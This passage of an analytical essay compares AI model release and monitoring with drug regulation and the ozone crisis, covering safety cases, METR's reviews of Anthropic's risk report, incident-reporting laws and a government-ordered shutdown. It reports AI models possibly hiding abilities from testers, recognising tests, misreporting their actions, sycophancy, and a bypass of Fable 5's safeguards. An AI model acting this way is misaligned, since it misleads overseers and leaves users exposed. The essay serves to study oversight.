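Reviewers can also ask for another test. Suppose six more months of testing would show for certain whether the drug is dangerous. If the drug is safe, 50 people die because of the delay, so testing first leads to 47.5 expected deaths. In the starting case, that is slightly worse than releasing the drug immediately, which leads to 45. If the harm would go unnoticed for ten times as long, immediate release leads to 450 expected deaths, and testing first is much better.

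The calculation helps explain how the FDA could reasonably reject thalidomide in 1960 and accept it in 1998, when everyone knew it harmed embryos. The drug was just one more sleeping pill in 1960, but by 1998 it treated a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA also allowed it only with controls that greatly reduced the expected harm. Doctors and patients had to register, and women had to test negative for pregnancy before starting, use two forms of contraception and repeat the test every month.

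It also shows why sellers are poor judges of their own products. A company that expected to get all the benefit and pay for only a tenth of the harm would calculate a threshold of 100 ÷ (100 + 90), or 53%, instead of the correct 10%. Real companies also lose customers and reputation when a product hurts people, but a company racing a competitor may discount those losses.

For AI models, the threshold depends heavily on the kind of harm. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days, so a closely watched release could be justified despite a moderate risk of such a fault. But once a model has given someone instructions for a biological weapon, nobody can recall them. The acceptable probability of harm on that scale is so small that no feasible number of clean tests could show that a model meets it, so the decision has to rest on an argument about what the model can do and what would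 stop it from causing that harm.

### What a safety case must contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators already write them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

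Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. It assesses the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, and divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have hidden from testers. Others are that the known misbehaviour would do little expected harm, that severe misbehaviour across all situations is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that the company's safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. Another is that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. The report also lists reasons the argument might fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

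A reader can challenge a safety case one claim at a time, which is hard to do with a list of test scores. But the claims depend on one another. A model with strong hidden abilities might do well on the behaviour tests because it recognised them, and might also get past the safeguards. A safety case therefore has to list any single mistake that would defeat several claims at once.

It also needs to state exactly which system and which uses it covers, what harm it rules out, and what evidence would show that one of its assumptions no longer holds. Grünenthal's claim that thalidomide was harmless did not specify which uses it covered, which was enough to fail this standard.

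*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main arguments that a model is safe into four types. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. The fourth type, for much more advanced systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to trust. The argument from inability is the easiest to support with today's tests, but it stops working as models become more capable.

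### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's staff, and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

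The review before staff use matters because the model gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code once staff start using it. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and requires tests of how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. The nearest equivalent in drug law is the 1962 rule that made companies file a plan before giving an experimental drug to patients.

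During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it believes that training a model to behave as intended is not yet enough to prevent harm. Isolation is no longer possible after public release, so OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour, along with filters, monitoring and investigation of misuse. This means it relies more on a protection it considers insufficient by itself just as the number of users jumps. More testing before release reduces this problem, but the tests have to be good enough to justify that greater reliance.

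OpenAI also decides whether its own evidence is sufficient. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" abilities cannot go on sale until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are needed, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, as the 1962 amendments did. But those people work for the company that decides whether they have met that burden, and the word "sufficiently" is open to wide interpretation.

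A developer can still decide not to release its own model. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of a new model over doubts about whether it stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to do harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Barez also warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem.

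### METR's October verdict and why it expires

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misbehaving models low as of July 2026. But they reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

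METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR agreed that the risk was low mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because strong safeguards contained them. Strong safeguards would probably still work on a more capable model, but a verdict based on limited capabilities needs to be checked again soon. Someone who reads only the verdict could easily assume it also applies to the next model. It covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, and by the time it appeared on October 20, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

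METR's other reviews also have limits that matter for later models:

- In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. No developer has that evidence when it decides whether to release a model.
- In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about models that automate research. The argument covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models only.
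- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

When AI progress speeds up, a judgment that a model is safe because its abilities are limited stays valid for less time. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic's models in November, abilities that would have taken a year to reach a dangerous level will take about six months. It is uncertain how far a model is from that level, so a cautious developer would repeat the assessment well before six months have passed.

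In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even for a period of months. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that good results on behaviour tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol recorded similar caveats, but nothing happened when conditions changed. METR (2026) would rather assess a whole company at regular intervals than one model on its release date, because a company's own staff may use a more capable model long before the public sees it. A developer could combine these approaches by setting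 a date for the next assessment and holding it earlier if a new model does much better than the last.

### Should governments approve AI models as they approve drugs?

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), an early case for drug-style regulation, proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop applied the idea to large AI models in *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They argue that developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and that a regulator with the power to refuse approval can make them produce the evidence. Kelsey's experience supports this, since Richardson-Merrell answered her letters because it could not sell the drug otherwise.

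Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) argue the opposite in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Building a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so a licensing system would have to control more and more developers. Licensing could also concentrate the market in a few large companies, and a flaw in one widely used model would then affect more people.

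Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more sympathetic, but they see several ways in which AI fits the drug model poorly. A drug company applies to treat a named condition with a fixed compound. With AI, they point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), it is hard to define the product a regulator would approve, nobody can yet list the possible harms with confidence, and many parties modify and use a model after its developer releases it. Speed is another difficulty, since a standard FDA review takes about ten months and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Some supporters of approval would welcome a slower pace.

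OpenAI's own position has moved. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license models above a certain level of ability. In September 2026, OpenAI wanted Congress to require testing, independent assessment and incident reports from the few companies with the most capable models, but Lehane (2026), who set out this position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, did not ask for licences.

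Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that critics said would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of these critics, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, also criticised the company for dropping its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the bill better, but defended the change to its safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

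The objections are strongest against requiring a regulator to certify that an AI model is safe, since the science for that does not exist yet. A filing rule like the one in the American drug law of 1938 would demand less. The developer of a highly capable model would submit its safety case and wait for a short fixed period, which a reviewer could restart if the case left out an obvious use or harm. In April 2025, a reviewer could have asked OpenAI for its sycophancy results, much as Kelsey asked about the use of thalidomide in pregnancy.

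Such a rule would do little about models that developers in other countries release for anyone to download. It would also share the main weakness of the 1938 law, under which a product went on sale if nobody objected. The agency would need enough skilled reviewers to read every case before the period ran out, and managers who would support them when a company complained about the delay.

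## Watching after release and withdrawing a product

Some harms appear only when a product is in use, even if the decision to release it was sound. Someone then has to notice the harms, trace them to the product and take it out of use. With both thalidomide and CFCs, somebody had telling evidence of the harm months before the public heard about it.

### How doctors traced the birth defects to thalidomide

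The first child affected by thalidomide was born in December 1956. The father worked for Grünenthal and had brought home samples of the drug for his wife. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist named Weidenbach described a baby with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs are short or missing. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, he found no similar case in the German medical literature, or in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913. He did not establish until 1965 that the mother had taken a flu remedy containing thalidomide.

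By August 1961, Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, estimated that severe defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in his city, and probably at least 100 times as common in some towns further west. He was sure they had a single cause but could not identify it. When he asked one family what drugs the mother had taken in pregnancy, they listed ten but did not mention Contergan.

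Another paediatrician, Weicker, nearly identified the cause that month. Contergan appeared in five of his 20 case histories, but someone had wrongly told him that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such births, so he reasonably dropped the idea. When he rechecked his larger collection in November, he found evidence of the drug in 34 cases.

The Sydney obstetrician William McBride suspected thalidomide after only three cases. He delivered a baby with phocomelia on May 4, 1961, and two more babies with similar limb defects were born at his hospital by June 8. The only drug in all three mothers' notes was Distaval, the local brand of thalidomide. The hospital had about 4,000 births a year, or roughly 390 in those five weeks. If such defects normally occurred once in 10,000 births, the chance of three or more in that time would have been about 1 in 100,000. Among thousands of hospitals,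 a cluster that unlikely will sometimes occur by chance, so McBride had a strong reason to investigate but not yet proof.

McBride persuaded the hospital to stop using the drug on June 13. He twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test it in animals, but the professor thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense. McBride also told the Australian staff of Distillers, who promised to inform London. The London office received his report on November 21, more than five months after the hospital stopped using the drug.

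Lenz moved much faster once he had a suspect. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* follows him through November 1961:

- On November 11 and 12 he visited two families who mentioned Contergan. One father suspected it because he had read that it damaged nerves.
- On November 15 he telephoned Grünenthal, and the next day he wrote demanding that it withdraw the drug until someone had shown it to be safe.
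- That weekend he told a conference of paediatricians that he suspected a drug, without naming it.
- On November 20 and 21 Grünenthal's representatives met him, asked for his records and warned him of legal consequences if his accusations were false.
- On November 24, at a meeting with health officials, the company agreed only to a label warning against use in pregnancy.
- On November 26 a Sunday newspaper published the story, and within hours Grünenthal announced the withdrawal.

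The company told the German medical association that it was acting because "press reports have undermined the basis of scientific discussion". Worldwide, 10,000 or more children were born with malformations and many others died before birth, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

Grünenthal had also received warnings about nerve damage two years earlier. Its representatives had been hearing of numbness, giddiness and cold hands and feet since April 1959. When a neurologist named Voss wrote to the company that October about three patients, it replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". Voss could not check this, because only Grünenthal could see all the reports.

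Later evidence greatly strengthened the link between thalidomide and birth defects. McBride wrote in *The Lancet* in December that almost 20% of babies exposed to the drug had severe defects, compared with about 1.5% of all babies. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the typical defects in 0.17% of Hamburg's newborns, or about 1 in 590, while other malformations had not become more common. If doctors had merely started recording defects more carefully, those should have risen too. Josef Warkany, who had doubted the link, said the real proof came when the epidemic ended after the withdrawal.

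### What NASA did with its low ozone readings

NASA's software flagged doubtful ozone readings but never deleted them, according to Richard McPeters, who led the team that processed the satellite data. A popular story holds that NASA missed the ozone hole over Antarctica because the software threw away low readings. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) includes McPeters's reply to a statistician who asked NASA about the story while trying to find its source.

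Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and a typical amount is 300. NASA's satellite instrument took about 50 million readings a year. Technical faults spoiled some of them, so the software flagged any reading below 180 units as a possible error. This limit was reasonable because nobody had reliably measured ozone that low before 1983.

NASA was processing its data about nine months late, so its scientists didn't see the October 1983 readings until the middle of 1984, when the number of flags jumped. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), two team members' account, describes how they first suspected the satellite, which had outlived its one-year design life. After ruling out a satellite fault, they compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units.

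The satellite's low readings were correct, and the station's operators had measured light at the wrong wavelengths. NASA had good reason to trust the station, though. *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument* (Fleig, Bhartia and colleagues, 1986) found that the two had agreed well in most years. New readings from the station in October 1984 confirmed the low values, and in December the NASA team submitted a summary for a conference the following August. Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published first, in *Nature*, in May 1985.

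Farman's group had correct readings from its station at Halley Bay, but did not send them to the archive that NASA used. Jonathan Shanklin, a member of the group, wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units. His letter went to a NASA site that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone passed it to the satellite team. Gavin Schmidt had often told the popular story himself, but in *What did NASA know?* (2017) he blames poor communication between separate groups more than overconfidence in software.

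Farman was less forgiving, saying in an interview quoted in a comment on Schmidt's article that NASA had been flagging something like 70% of its October data without telling anyone. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours, but they are defending their own work. The December 1984 conference summary supports them on the main point, that they had recognised the low values before Farman's paper appeared.

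Extreme readings can also be wrong. NOAA, the US agency for weather and the oceans, describes ozone measurements of 110 to 120 units at an Antarctic station in 1958, as low as in today's ozone hole. Other stations measured normal amounts that year, and the low figures came from an unreliable photographic method.

An alarm system therefore needs a rule for what happens after a flag. Someone should count the flagged readings, publish the count and explain any sudden rise. They should also check the readings against more than one independent source, since NASA's only source was wrong. The same applies to software that monitors AI conversations. If it discards whatever it can't classify, it may discard the first signs of a harm nobody expected.

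Scientists had also predicted that CFCs would reduce total ozone by only about 1% a decade, with the first clear losses at a height of around 40 kilometres, so nobody was looking for a collapse over one continent within a few years.

### How drug-reaction reporting works

After thalidomide, governments created systems to collect suspicions like McBride's. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964. Doctors and, in many countries, patients use these systems to report suspected drug reactions. Reviewers then look for reactions reported more often than expected, and researchers follow up the most worrying ones by comparing people who took the drug with similar people who didn't.

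Reviewers often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they compare reports with other reports. Suppose that 20 of a drug's 400 reports mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs:

(20 ÷ 400) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

Liver failure makes up five times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. That is a reason to investigate, but the drug may not be the cause, because doctors may be giving it to people who already have liver disease.

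The American system for monitoring vaccines shows how the steps work together. In 2021, doctors noticed several cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. Later analysis of pooled reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that reviewers could have seen this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start.

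The greatest weakness is that most reactions go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put under-reporting as high as 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Canadian researchers counted 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin dies and peels away, over six years, but doctors had reported only 4% of them to the national programme. At one Australian hospital, however, 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Thirty reports could therefore represent 750 cases at the Canadian rate or about 42 at the Australian one.

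Reporting rates also change over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* notes that people report more about new drugs and about reactions in the news, and that researchers can't separate these effects. A rise in reports may therefore reflect only news coverage of the drug.

Reporting works worst for harms that are already common. Doctors noticed phocomelia, and later the cancer in the daughters of women who took DES, because both were very rare. Heart attacks are common in older people, so few doctors would blame one on a painkiller. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after launch, because a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Loneliness and poor exam results are also common, so user reports alone are unlikely to show whether chatbots cause them.

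### What developers can see and outsiders can't

A developer that hosts its own model can see far more than Grünenthal could, because every conversation passes through its computers. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar conversations and has Claude describe each group, partly to find uses that nobody expected. OpenAI has tracked known kinds of misbehaviour from week to week. But a developer sees only the conversations, so it may never learn that someone stopped taking their medicine or seeing their friends.

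Outsiders rely mainly on incident databases, which mostly collect news stories about AI. Dai and colleagues point out that these databases can show roughly how often the press covers each kind of harm, but not how a particular model behaves. When they looked, the newest entry in one database was about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, which was a misuse of the system and revealed nothing about its faults.

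They propose a system closer to the one for vaccines. Anyone affected by a particular AI product could report a bad experience, and an administrator would pool the reports and act when an agreed pattern appeared. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A developer running the system would have the most information and could fix the fault, but could also ignore the results. An outside body would be more independent but would have little information beyond the reports.

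Pooling complaints matters because a pattern can go unnoticed when each one is handled separately. The US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no case in which the regulator took further action because of the pooled complaints, although academics have found worrying trends in them.

Social media has served as a rough substitute. Posts on Twitter helped expose ChatGPT's sycophantic update in April 2025, and Dai and colleagues suggest the posts spread because the flattery was funny and affected nearly everyone. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days but did not add a standard test for delusions until October. The difference in publicity explains only part of the delay, because delusions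 are harder to fix than a single bad update.

Public posts can still provide an early warning. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum in which posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted the change almost as it happened. But without OpenAI's usage data, they could not have known how many people used ChatGPT this way or whether the new model had caused the increase.

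To calculate a rate of harm, outsiders would need the number of people using each model, broken down at least by age and country. They would also need to know which version and safeguards each group received, and how many conversations the developer's monitors had flagged. Weicker correctly suspected thalidomide but dropped the idea because he was wrong about who took it. A researcher who compares complaints about two chatbots without knowing how many people use each could make the same mistake.

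Monitoring is patchy even in medicine. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They recommend testing separately whether the patient population has changed and whether the tool has become less accurate. Their proposal covers tools that make diagnoses and predictions, but not chatbots.

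### Which incidents the law requires developers to report

Three laws now require, or will soon require, developers of the most powerful models to tell the authorities about serious incidents.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
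| Main incidents covered | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Closely modelled on California's |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

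California's law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The sycophantic update would not have qualified. The break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests probably would not have qualified either, since nobody reported an injury.

The EU's rules cover more, because the Code includes serious harm to one person's mental health. But the developer first has to recognise that its model led to the harm, which is difficult when the person was already ill. All three laws are designed for separate, identifiable events, so if a chatbot made a million people slightly lonelier, there might be no single incident to report.

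These laws also give outsiders little data. California keeps individual reports out of its public records and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. It lets the public report incidents too, which could be the start of a pooled system if officials look for patterns in the reports they receive.

### A recall ordered by the government

At the meeting of November 24, one doctor said thalidomide "must disappear out of the last drawer in every house". A company that hosts an AI model doesn't have to collect it from users' homes, because it can switch the model off.

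On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, but did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

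Anthropic said the government's concern arose from a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find and potentially exploit software flaws. According to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), the department lifted the limits on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

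As a recall, this worked well in some ways. Outsiders found a fault, the government acted, and a company withdrew two products from all users at once. The more powerful model then returned under tighter conditions, as thalidomide did in 1998.

Export controls suited the problem badly, however, because they distinguish people by nationality, and an American criminal could have used the same method to get round the safeguards. American users lost access only because Anthropic chose to comply by shutting the models down completely. A recall law written for AI could specify what evidence justifies a withdrawal, which users and features it covers, and what the company must show before the model returns.

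### When users want the model back

Some users object strongly when a company retires a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again and signed petitions.

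Their objections deserve some weight because people had built work and routines around the model. But protest is a poor guide to whether a product is safe. Patients also asked for DES, which did not help them. If a chatbot makes people dependent, the most dependent users may fight hardest to keep it.

People reported sadness near the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, which suggests that sudden removal can also cause distress. For a slow harm such as dependence, a developer can give notice and point people to other support. If a model is helping attackers, the developer has to be able to switch it off the same day.

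### Published weights and gases already in the air

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them later. It can stop offering the file, warn people and release a safer version, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Asbestos poses a similar problem because many older British buildings still contain it long after the ban, and their owners have to keep track of it and avoid disturbing it.

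*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, check or restrict AI models while they are running. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but they work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Controls that depend on a hosting company are much less effective when someone runs the model on their own machine, and people can remove a model's internal safeguards by retraining it. Controls outside the model and its host, such as screening DNA orders, can still work.

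CFCs show how long such a product can last. CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average, so the share of any release that remains after 50 years is:

e^(−50/100) = 61%

Governments could not remove the CFCs already in the air, but they could stop companies from making more. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. It at first required countries only to halve their production and use of CFCs. It also required regular scientific reviews, and as the evidence grew, governments tightened the limits to a complete phase-out.

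The ozone hole's role in the treaty is not entirely clear. Bhartia and McPeters note that plans to phase out the gases began before the hole was discovered, and say it is arguable that the hole did not directly influence the signing in 1987. They have no doubt that it made the public and politicians more willing to accept the phase-out. Schmidt thinks that if Farman had not reported the hole, another group would have, soon enough to affect the negotiations in a similar way.

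Independent monitoring was still necessary after the ban because the official figures showed no problem. Governments had reported that CFC-11 production had ended, but in 2018 scientists reported that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than it should have been if that were true. Researchers used measurements to trace much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The ozone layer is now recovering. American scientists ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that, if countries keep to the treaty, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

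CFCs are an imperfect comparison for published weights. Models lose users as better ones appear, which happens much faster than CFCs break down. But governments could inspect the factories that made CFCs, whereas anyone can copy a file at almost no cost, so there is no production to shut down after release. Before publishing weights, a developer can offer the model as a hosted service for several months and watch how people use it while it is still possible to withdraw it. The developer would also need to test a copy with the safeguards removed, because the hosted version would not show what people could do without them.
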